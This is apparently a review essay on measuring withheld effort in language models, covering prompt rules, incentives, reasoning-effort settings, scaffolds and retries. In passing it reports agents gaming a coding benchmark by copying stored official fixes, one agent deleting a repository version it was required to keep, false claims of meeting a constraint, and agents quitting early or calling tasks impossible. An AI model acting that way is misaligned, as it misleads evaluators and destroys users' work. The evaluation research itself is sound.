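Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added a trivial rule to the prompt and measured how much of the answer disappeared. Their 40 prompts were ordinary requests, such as explaining how vaccines work, and their eight rules banned things like commas, colons, bullet points or the word "the". In one example, banning commas shortened an answer by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

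The study tested seven instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to answer requests rather than merely continue text. All seven lost comprehensiveness, by 14% to 48% depending on the model and the judge. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answer had followed the rule, found losses of 17% to 47% on the three models they rated. Coverage and helpfulness fell further than readability, so the evaluators were not just reacting to style.

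The researchers also had GPT-4o extract factual claims from the unrestricted answers and look for them in the restricted ones. It found only 49.8% of them. Two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims, so ordinary variation may account for part of the loss.

The researchers used two passes to test whether the models could write full answers under these rules. The model first answered freely, then rewrote its answer under the rule. The table gives the length of each version as a share of the unrestricted answer, averaged over the bans on commas and on "the".

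| Model | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen's explanation of vaccines, for instance, was 402 words long when the prompt had no rule. It fell to a 55-word paragraph when the prompt banned "the", and rose to 323 words when the model rewrote its own draft.

The free draft shows that the model knew the material, since nobody supplied any facts, and the rewrite shows that it could express most of that material under the rule. If it had both the knowledge and the skill, the 55-word answer must have had another cause, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call a planning failure: when the question and the rule arrive together, the model plans a short answer from the start. Qwen is a partial exception. Its comma-free rewrites recovered only 40% of the original length, which suggests that it did have trouble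 writing without commas.

The evidence against missing knowledge is strong, but the evidence for planning is incomplete because only the second-pass prompt told the model to keep the answer comprehensive. Some of the recovery may therefore come from that instruction. A third condition could test this by giving the model both the rule and the instruction in a single pass. If the full answer came back, the model needed only one more sentence in the prompt. Otherwise, it would seem to need a draft to work from, and might be unable to follow the rule and write a complete answer at the same time.

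The researchers also looked for the plan inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal activations, to predict the length of each answer before the model had written any of it. Across five instruction-tuned models, the best probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length. On two base models, they did worse than predicting the average every time. The probes could have done well without finding a plan, because the data included every question both with and without a rule. A probe could just detect the rule and predict a short answer. Such a probe would do best on the models whose answers shrank most, which is the pattern the researchers found.

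The base models are better evidence. Under the same rules, Qwen's base model improved by 7%, while its instruction-tuned version lost 48%. Llama's base model lost 8% and its tuned version lost 26%. For Mistral, the base model lost 11% and the tuned version lost 17%. The base models' original answers scored around 6 out of 10, compared with between 8 and 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. But the gap for Qwen is too large for that to explain all of it. The researchers think instruction tuning teaches a few templates for good answers, with headings and numbered steps, and that a model gives a minimal reply when a rule blocks the template.

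Commercial system prompts contain rules of this kind. When the researchers told Qwen to skip openers such as "Certainly!", its answers fell from 448 words to 113. An evaluator who uses such a prompt in the default arm would find a large gap between default and best effort, and a single line about style might account for most of it.

### Tips, threats and exhortation

An instruction to be complete specifies what the answer should contain, while an incentive such as a tip or a threat only gives the model a reason to do well. In late 2023, a social media post claimed that models answer better when the user offers a tip, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Google co-founder Sergey Brin later said that models tend to do better under threat.

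*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on five models with 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. The researchers ran each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt offered a trillion dollars, another threatened to kick a puppy, and a third was an email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed. Of 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and 14 of those involved two of Google's Gemini Flash models. Most of the effects were small. The email made the Gemini models perform worse because they sometimes replied to it instead of answering the question. The one notable gain, nearly 10 percentage points on the engineering questions, came from giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment.

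Scores on single questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Many of the large swings are probably due to chance, because there were nearly 12,000 comparisons with only 25 runs per prompt. With that many runs, the score on a question that a model gets right half the time will often move by 14 points through luck.

Newer models gave the same result. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and copying distorted text. The models did the tasks with five different prompts. Some prompts promised $0.50 for each correct answer, some said there was no payment, and some told the model to act as a human participant. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% with every prompt. Each average comes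 from 3,680 answers, enough to rule out an overall effect of more than about three points.

Belotti and colleagues' experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that a language model has no "effort margin" and always works as hard as its architecture allows. All five prompts, including the control, told the model to solve each task "as accurately as possible". The researchers also set adjustable models to high reasoning effort and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for more work. Accuracy on addition was already 100% without any mention of money, so it couldn't improve. And although a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, the number of tokens can vary, as GPT-4o's two essays show.

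Discouragement also changes how much a model does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short statements before more than 1,300 varied tasks. When told that the task was pointless or that trying hard would make no difference, five models wrote shorter answers, which a judge rated lower on effort and quality. Encouraging statements had mixed effects across models. Of these, the threat of losing money had the most consistent effect. It lengthened every model's answers and generally raised quality more than the offer of a reward did. Gneezy and colleagues had framed their payment to pupils as a loss for a similar reason. However, longer answers are weak evidence of better work, and Nahum and colleagues found larger gains in apparent effort than in performance.

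The most useful comparison is between an incentive and a plain request for effort on the same tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. They first identified each model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's text won a competition. Three language models judged pairs of texts blind, in both orders. Texts written for a highly preferred outcome beat texts written for a dispreferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

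When Zhou and Ackerman instead told the models how important the competition was and how necessary it was to perform well, the new texts won 76.8% of the time. The improvement was significant in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. So general encouragement can help, even when the prompt doesn't specify what work is missing.

Part of this gain may come from length. The exhortation added an average of 66 words to incident reports and 17 to essays, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Length is unlikely to explain the result for translations, which won 61.8% of the time and mainly became more fluent. A win rate also doesn't measure how much the texts improved, since texts that were all only slightly better would still win every time.

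The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier studies. An essay can nearly always be a little fuller or better phrased, and a judge comparing two essays will notice the difference. But a multiple-choice question has one right answer, and telling a model that the answer matters doesn't help if the model can't identify it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found results consistent with this explanation, as emotional statements in front of the questions rarely made much difference to the accuracy of three models on six benchmarks.

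### Naming the missing work

Suppose a model has listed five challenges out of eight. "Give all eight challenges, numbered 1 to 8" specifies what is missing and when to stop. "This is very important to my career" doesn't specify what to change, so the model might polish the five items, lengthen them or add a warmer introduction. There is also a mechanical reason to expect the numbered instruction to work, since after a fifth numbered item it should make "6" a more likely continuation than the end token.

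Checking an answer against the request works in a similar way. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions at once only about 15% of the time. Having the model compare its answer with the instructions and fix what it missed roughly doubled that rate. Because this check is an extra pass, it belongs in a capability-matched comparison only if the default arm also gets a second pass.

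None of these experiments directly compares naming the missing parts with general encouragement. A direct test would compare the ordinary prompt with two versions that each add one sentence, either general encouragement or a list of the parts to include. On a task with countable parts, the list should work better than encouragement if models mostly fail by leaving things out. If encouragement worked just as well, the models would not have needed reminding what the parts were.

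The list must include only what the ordinary prompt already asked for. Ma and Liu's quantum prompt asked for Bell's inequalities, and both models skipped them by default, so repeating the request would give the models no new information. If the prompt had asked only for "the foundations of quantum mechanics", naming Bell's inequalities would be a hint about physics, and a better answer might reflect the evaluator's knowledge.

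An instruction to do more can also tell the model how to do the task if it names a step towards the answer. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, found that models often gave wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about pictures they could describe correctly. GPT-4o got 60% of the questions right but 84% of the descriptions. Telling it to describe the relevant part of the picture before answering raised its score on the questions to 71%. Zhao and colleagues call the original failures laziness, but the original question never asked for a description, so the added instruction told the model how to find the answer as well as asking it to do more.

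## What happens when the reasoning-effort setting is raised?

Zhao and colleagues' extra instruction improved the models' answers partly by telling them how to find those answers. Raising a reasoning-effort setting avoids this problem because it adds no information about the task. The user picks a level from a list such as none, low, medium, high, extra-high and max, and at higher levels the model usually reasons longer before answering. An agent may also plan more and use its tools more often. The model, prompt, tools and grader stay the same, so the setting seems ideal for creating an elicited arm.

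Whether the two arms also have the same budget depends on how the developer built the setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. With Qwen3, software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a limit, so a run with a small limit may fail only because it ran out of tokens. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to an effort keyword in the system prompt. Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that went over a token budget during training, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with an effort value and a penalty for every token. Models trained in these ways could keep reasoning at low effort, but their training makes them likely to stop sooner. That is withheld effort in the sense used here, even though the user requested it by choosing the low level.

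Nothing in these training methods guarantees that a model will do at least as well at a higher level on every task.

### Tasks gained and lost by eight models

Sun and colleagues tested four proprietary models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) and four whose weights anyone can download (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). They varied each model's effort level while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed.

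Two of their benchmarks need only a single reply. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which each model attempted four times. The other two test agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software projects, of which Sun and colleagues used 44. Because agent runs are expensive, they ran each of these tasks only once at each effort level.

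The table gives the percentage correct at low effort and at the highest level tested, for four of the models.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 |

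Scores mostly rise, and the weakest of the three OpenAI models gains the most. But the totals don't show which tasks a model solved at the lower level and failed at the higher one, like the five losses in the earlier 100-task example. Sun and colleagues call these the regression set, which would be empty if more effort never hurt. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest levels.

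When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's reasoning effort from high to extra-high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five more tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling's total rose by 16 questions from low to medium effort, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low.

When GPT-5.6-sol's effort was raised, thirteen tasks changed between pass and fail. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time, so this result doesn't show that extra effort made the model worse. Sun and colleagues looked into this using published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher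 level failed. Even so, every model lost at least one task each time effort went up a level, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 and gained 7 between high and extra-high.

They report that these losses occur at about the rate chance would produce, so they call them observed reversals, not evidence that more effort lowered the odds of success. With only four runs at each level, luck alone can often produce a reversal. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a task on each run at both levels, it has a 68% chance of solving it at least once in four runs and a 32% chance of failing all four. About one time in five, it will therefore solve the task at the lower effort but not at the higher, and appear to have lost it. An apparent gain is equally likely.

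### Extra work on tasks the model could already do

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of additional effort using only the tasks that a model solved at every level. From low to extra-high effort, the average cost of these tasks on Terminal-Bench rose 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 times for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and each new call had to process the whole history of the run again. The largest difference across all models and benchmarks was a case where the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

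An evaluator can't measure withheld effort by counting tokens, because a run that stops early with a correct answer leaves out only work that the task didn't need.

The names of the levels also don't reliably show how much work the model does. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-luna did less thinking at each step but averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much.

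Much of the extra work at high effort was checking. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the actions in a sample of agent runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more often at the higher level, whether they passed the task at both levels or failed it at both. Checking does not always catch the error that makes a run fail. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest level reported that its output met a numerical constraint, but the output failed the grader's check of that constraint. The model's low-effort run had passed. In another Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote the history of a code repository and removed a saved version that the task required it to keep.

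Because high effort is often unnecessary, Sun and colleagues had models start at the lowest level and move to the highest only if an external check showed that the first attempt had failed. For all eight models and all four benchmarks, this policy did at least as well as always using the highest level. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, and its cost fell by 17%. (These percentages leave out one of the 89 tasks.) But the policy needs a reliable checker, and it gives the model a second attempt, which would help even without a change in effort.

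The DeepSWE results separate these two effects. GPT-5.6-luna solved 2.8% of the tasks with two attempts at low effort, 57.1% with a low-effort attempt followed by an extra-high one, and 70.6% with two at extra-high. Each case allowed two attempts, so this is strong evidence that raising the setting can get the model to do a great deal of work that it doesn't do at low effort. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 59.6%, 76.8% and 79.9%.

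Sun and colleagues also asked the models to choose their own effort level after reading each task. Their choices were not consistently better than random ones. A model that does too little on a hard task may therefore be unable to predict reliably that the task is hard.

### How a stored answer inflated the gap

Each SWE-Bench Pro task gives an agent a copy of a software project and asks it to fix a problem that the project's programmers later fixed. In the original version of the benchmark, the copy could include the project's later history, which contained the programmers' fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort.

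In one case, GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning off worked out the repair from the problem description and the code in 15 calls. At the extra-high setting, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix and copied it over its own. It confirmed that the two files were identical before submitting. The grader passed both runs, but the second cost about five times as much.

Sun and colleagues then ran the same 44 tasks in a corrected environment, where they removed the old history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6-sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, while its score at low effort fell only from 61.4% to 59.1%. The gap of 16 percentage points between the two settings on the original benchmark disappeared in the corrected version.

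The same comparison for all eight models, calculated from the scores that Sun and colleagues published, shows that GPT-5.6-sol was not unusual.

| Model | Levels compared | Gap in original (points) | Gap in corrected version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | Low to extra-high | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Low to extra-high | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Low to extra-high | 15.9 | 0.0 |
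| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low to extra-high | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | High to max | 4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | Low to max | 47.7 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Low to max | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Low to max | 25.0 | 18.2 |

The gap shrank for every model, and the average fell from 26 points to 8. Each figure is rough, since one task is worth 2.3 points and the agents attempted each task once. The corrected gaps may also be somewhat too small. The restrictions blocked GPT-5.6-sol from looking up answers online, but it still tried in 68.2% of its extra-high runs, which may have used effort that could have gone into the repair. The benchmark's rules also count any run costing more than $5 as a failure, which affects expensive high-effort runs most.

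This kind of inflation is easy to miss because the original comparison seems to be capability-matched. The setting gave the model no new information, and the fix was available at both levels, but the model searched more thoroughly at the higher one. In a sense it withheld effort at the lower level, but only in searching for a stored answer, which doesn't show whether it could have repaired the code. So the evaluator has to read the successful high-effort runs as well as the failed default ones.

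### Comparing runs of the same length

A higher effort level could raise the score because the model reasons better from the start or because it reasons for longer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these explanations by comparing runs at the same length. They let gpt-oss finish a question at low or medium effort, counted the tokens in its reasoning, and cut off a high-effort run on the same question at that number of tokens. For both runs, they then closed the reasoning and recorded which answer option the model gave the highest probability.

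The experiment tested two sizes of gpt-oss on two sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The models answered each question three times at each effort level. In all eight comparisons, the lower effort level was more accurate at the matched length, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points.

The runs were compared at the point where the lower-effort run reached its conclusion, when the high-effort run was usually still in the middle of its work. The result therefore doesn't show that gpt-oss reasons better at low effort.

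To check this, Carlon and colleagues also stopped every run at 512 tokens, regardless of effort level. The lower levels scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher than high effort, mostly because of questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. On questions where both runs were still reasoning, the differences were small and went in both directions. When allowed to finish, gpt-oss could be more accurate at high effort.

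The effort levels differ in style from early on. At low effort, gpt-oss's opening text contained more digits and mathematical symbols, and at high effort it mentioned alternative approaches more often. A simple classifier could identify the level from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But the accuracy results suggest that most of the gain from higher effort comes later, because the model keeps working past the point where it would have stopped at a lower level.

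The same method helps in studying prompts that shorten reasoning. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. The model's reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter, but its accuracy at any given cut-off changed little, so the prompt mainly made it stop sooner rather than reason more efficiently. The size of the announced limit had almost no effect on reasoning length. On GPQA Diamond, the median length was about 3,740 tokens with an announced limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384.

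A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at the 512-token cut-off from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of that gain remained on questions where neither run had finished, so this instruction seems to have changed the reasoning itself.

A tight token limit puts the high-effort arm at a disadvantage, even when the same limit applies to both arms. The 2,048-token cap in Belotti and colleagues' experiment may have cut off some of the work they were trying to measure.

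### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Token limits may also explain a result in *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In each question, a model sees seven images from inside a simulated physics apparatus, such as a set of pendulums or a heated plate. It must work out which controls someone outside operated at each of six steps, and it scores only if it gets all six right. On 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, but the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

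Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more effort depends on how well a model uses the extra deliberation. They suggest that a model may notice more details in the images at high effort and then misread them. This could be true, but the cap on output may also have affected the results. The cap was 8,192 tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6,144 for Gemini. If a model finished without a usable answer, the researchers made one more request at low effort, for up to 2,048 tokens. If Gemini often reached its cap at high effort, some of its "high-effort" answers came from these low-effort requests. Raising the cap, or counting how often each effort level needed the extra request, would test this.

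The results for individual apparatuses are harder to interpret because each score comes from only ten questions. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on an optical apparatus, but that drop is a difference of two questions and could easily be luck.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis for businesses, found a similar division between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1, 26.3 and 24.4. At least some of Qwen's decline at high effort may come from filling its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Its window is shorter than the other models' windows, longer reasoning fills it sooner, and all 65 runs that filled the window were Qwen's.

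### When changing the level makes no difference

Finding no gap in scores is uninformative if the model already gets full marks at low effort. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Opus 5 to build two pieces of industrial software from written specifications, at each of five effort levels, in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*. It passed all 5 checks on a business accounting system at every level, while the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79. It also passed all 31 checks on a drawing program at every level, while the cost rose from $6.95 to $15.93.

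Liu and colleagues chose the drawing program because it seemed to leave room for improvement. The model initially scored 29 out of 31, failing the same two checks at all five effort levels. This pattern made them suspicious, and they found that the grader was wrong on both. An evaluator who trusted the grader might have concluded that the model couldn't perform the two operations at any effort level. Liu and colleagues rightly don't conclude from their result that effort doesn't matter.

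There may also be no gap because the setting had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues confirmed that each level sent a different request to the model's servers, but a model can behave the same way even when the request changes. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost exactly as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort on arithmetic problems. The paper concludes that the setting acts more as an upper limit than as a control on how much the model reasons. Sun and colleagues describe the opposite, with higher settings multiplying token use even on easy tasks. They tested other models, and some of their tasks took an agent dozens of steps, so both descriptions may be right for the cases they cover. An evaluator who finds no gap needs to check the token counts for each level before interpreting the result.

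An evaluator can also miss a gap by stopping one level too soon. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) asked agents to run experiments and give ranges for their predictions, and scored the ranges for accuracy and narrowness. Anthropic's Opus model scored 2.9 times better at high effort than at its default setting and 28 times better at extra-high, so an evaluator who treated high as its best effort would have missed most of the improvement. Its median output grew from 5,100 tokens at high to 47,000 at extra-high.

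### What each result implies about withheld effort

When a model scores higher at a higher effort setting, the most natural explanation is that it stopped too soon at the lower one. GPT-5.6-luna's results on DeepSWE are a good example, because it had the same number of attempts at each setting and the difference was far too large to be chance. To call this withheld effort, the evaluator also has to confirm that no token limit cut off the lower-effort runs and that the higher-effort runs solved the intended problem.

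Even then, the finding is about the lower level that the evaluator tested. A model that does less at "low" is behaving as its developer intended, so a gap between low and max is weak evidence about what users get when they leave the setting alone. In gpt-oss, the default is medium.

If the score stays the same, the evaluator should look at how far it could have risen and how much more work the model did. A model with full marks at low effort was already doing everything the task needed. A model that used ten times as many tokens and still failed the same tasks is more likely to be unable to do them, though it might succeed with a better prompt or scaffold. If the model's token use hardly changed, the comparison did not test the effect of more effort.

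When the score falls at a higher effort setting, the cause may be neither inability nor withheld effort. Suppose repeated runs confirm that a model can do a task at low effort but usually fails it at max. The low-effort runs show that it has the ability. If it did more work at max and used that work to undo a correct answer, it did not withhold effort. If a token limit stopped it before it could answer, the test is at fault. In each of these cases the highest setting underestimates what the model can do, so an evaluator looking for its best performance should also test the lower settings.

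## When do scaffolding and retries reveal ability, and when do they add it?

An evaluator can change the scaffold so that it prompts the model to continue when it stops, prompts it to make a plan, runs its code, or lets it start again. Some of these additions only give the model more chances to use abilities it already has. Others supply facts or tools, so a higher score doesn't show that the model could have done the task without them.

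The table lists common additions in rough order, from those closest to a plain request for effort to those that add the most capability.

| Addition | What it gives the model | What both arms need for a matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to keep going | A reason not to stop yet | The same limits on turns and tokens |
| Planning step | A suggestion about method | The same token budget |
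| Self-check | A suggestion about method, and often another pass | The same number of passes |
| Blind retries | More chances to succeed | The same number of attempts |
| Memory or summaries | Room for longer work, or lessons from earlier tasks | The same memory |
| Test results or a grader's verdict | Information about the answer | The same feedback |
| Tools | New ways of doing the task | The same tools |

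The order depends on the details. For example, notes that contain the solution to a very similar task help more than a calculator the task barely needs.

### Reminders to keep going

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* advises developers to tell agents to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI found that these three instructions together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, by "close to 20%".

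This figure is hard to interpret because the guide doesn't say whether 20% means percentage points. It also gives no separate number for the reminder to continue, though it attributes a 4% increase to explicit planning. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the tasks in OpenAI's scaffold. If that score includes the reminders, the score without them was about 35% if the increase was in percentage points, or about 46% if it was relative. The reminders about tools and planning also suggest a method, so only the reminder to continue is purely a demand for effort. OpenAI's full prompt for the benchmark also tells the model that there are hidden tests and that poor testing is the most common cause of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends the reminder to continue together with a higher reasoning-effort setting, so an evaluator would have to test the two separately.

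*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, attempted 41 difficult computer security tasks, and each run was scored by how many of 16 increasingly advanced results it achieved. Both arms had a limit of 2,000 turns, the same tools and the same access to the grader. In the default arm, a run ended when the model stopped calling tools. In the elicited arm, the software sent a fixed prompt to continue working each time the model stopped.

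The average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 results for DeepSeek's model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. More than nine in ten default runs ended because the model stopped with turns left. The elicited arm also summarised the history when it grew very long, so the message wasn't the only change. But few default runs ended because of a long history, and models in the elicited arm achieved new results after their first attempt to stop. Much of the gap therefore looks like withheld effort.

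The benefit of continuing soon faded. DeepSeek's model gained an average of 1.57 results between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when it tried to stop on 42% of its turns. It often wrote in its summaries that a result was impossible, but in 10.6% of those cases it later achieved that result. Kang and colleagues then had the software restart the model from a summary whenever it kept trying to stop, and told the model to write "I have not yet found a way" instead of "impossible". On the 21 tasks where an earlier model had achieved the most advanced result, MiMo's coverage over three runs was 32.4% by default, 53.3% with the simple message and 67.0% with this method. MiMo could evidently do more than it did with the simple message.

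A reminder sent after a model stops gives it both another turn and an instruction to continue. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent agents break rules, tested the effect of the extra turn alone by sending a marker line with no instruction. The marker significantly changed the rate of violations in only one of ten comparisons, so most of the reminders' effect on violations seems to come from the instruction. The same may not be true of their effect on success rates.

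An evaluator should check why the default runs ended before crediting a reminder with any improvement. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asked agents to turn their skills into cheap, reusable artifacts, 39 of 60 runs ended when the agent declared the task complete. The other 21 ran out of budget, so a reminder could not have extended them.

Extra activity isn't always useful either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents an information source that kept failing. When agents could see their budget, doubling it roughly doubled their calls to the source but didn't make them succeed more often. Coding agents can have the same problem, which the title of *Termination Lag* (2026) describes as "solve early but stop late". Reminding such agents to continue would only make them more expensive.

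### Plans and checks

A planning step gives a model guidance on how to work, but it can also keep the model working. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned planning on and off in one scaffold while keeping the model, tools, context limit and 300-step cap the same. With planning on, the model wrote a list of steps and saw it again on every turn.

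On SWE-bench Verified, planning raised the score of the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%. It also reduced the share of runs that ended before the model had edited any file from 68.6% to 27.8%, so much of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have stopped before attempting a repair. The three larger models scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower with planning, but none of those differences was significant. Two of them cost about 30% less to run with planning, mostly because they checked less after an edit.

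In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding planning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score, both on questions that require combining facts and on school mathematics. The model could write only 256 tokens per step, which may have left little room for both a plan and an answer. On the fact questions, it scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. An evaluator who assumes that the fullest scaffold brings out a small model's best performance can therefore underestimate the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations tested scored almost the same.

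METR's elicitation guidelines count it as a spurious failure when an agent submits an answer without checking it and has plenty of tokens left. METR suggests training the model further, or having the scaffold display the remaining budget and remind the model to check. It classifies some related habits as "tradeoffs", because a fix for one task may hurt another. For example, telling an agent to persist might help if it abandons each approach too easily, but would hurt if it already spends too long on hopeless ones. Evaluators can correct such failures during the test, or fix what they can on a separate set of practice tasks and count whatever remains as a real limitation.

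METR recommends using the best available scaffold and tools but doesn't ask for a comparison run at default effort with the same resources, so the resulting score doesn't measure withheld effort.

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a scaffold that blocks an edit or submission until the agent has examined enough of the relevant code. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold raised GPT-5-mini's score from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. Token use fell by 1.4% to 12.1% across four setups, so greater token use can't explain the improvement. But the agent also learns from each refusal that its evidence is insufficient, which it wouldn't learn from a plain reminder to be careful.

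*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) raises the same question. Its agents stopped after one shallow pass even with a reworded prompt, but continued when outside software blocked them from finishing. In one run, the software blocked the agent because its best result differed from the baseline by no more than noise. The agent was able to do more work, but it may not have been able to recognise that more was needed.

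### Ten attempts against one

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success in k = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.893. An evaluator who compared one default attempt with ten elicited attempts would report a gap of 69 percentage points, even though each attempt was equally likely to succeed.

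The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 80 also has an average success rate of 0.2, but it still solves only 20 when given ten attempts at each task.

The simplest remedy is to use the same k in both arms. In the example, both would score 0.893 and the gap would disappear. The size of a real gap, though, depends on k. If an instruction raises p from 0.2 to 0.4, the gap is 20 points with one attempt and 10 points with ten, because both arms are close to the maximum. If it raises p from 0.02 to 0.1, the gap is 8 points with one attempt and 47 with ten. Evaluators who allow retries should therefore publish the single-attempt gap too.

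Attempts can also use different numbers of tokens, so the arms need equal token budgets as well. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has spent 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens and seems likely to fail. A fresh attempt gets only the remaining 55,000 and loses everything the agent has learned about the code. The paper compares three options under the same token cap: restarting runs chosen by a failure predictor, restarting the same share of runs at random, and letting the agent continue. The random restarts show how much of any benefit comes simply from starting again.

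A high pass@k also doesn't guarantee that the user ends up with a right answer. If a model produces two good answers and eight bad ones, a user who picks one at random has a 20% chance of success. Picking is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, but for an essay or a medical opinion it may be harder than the task itself. The evaluator should therefore report separately how often someone without the grader's answers could pick out a correct attempt. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does this for coding agents, choosing one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. It compares its results with random choice and with an oracle that always finds a successful attempt if there is one. Its best method picked a working repair for 67.6% of tasks with one model and 71.4% with another.

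### What a grader's "wrong" gives away

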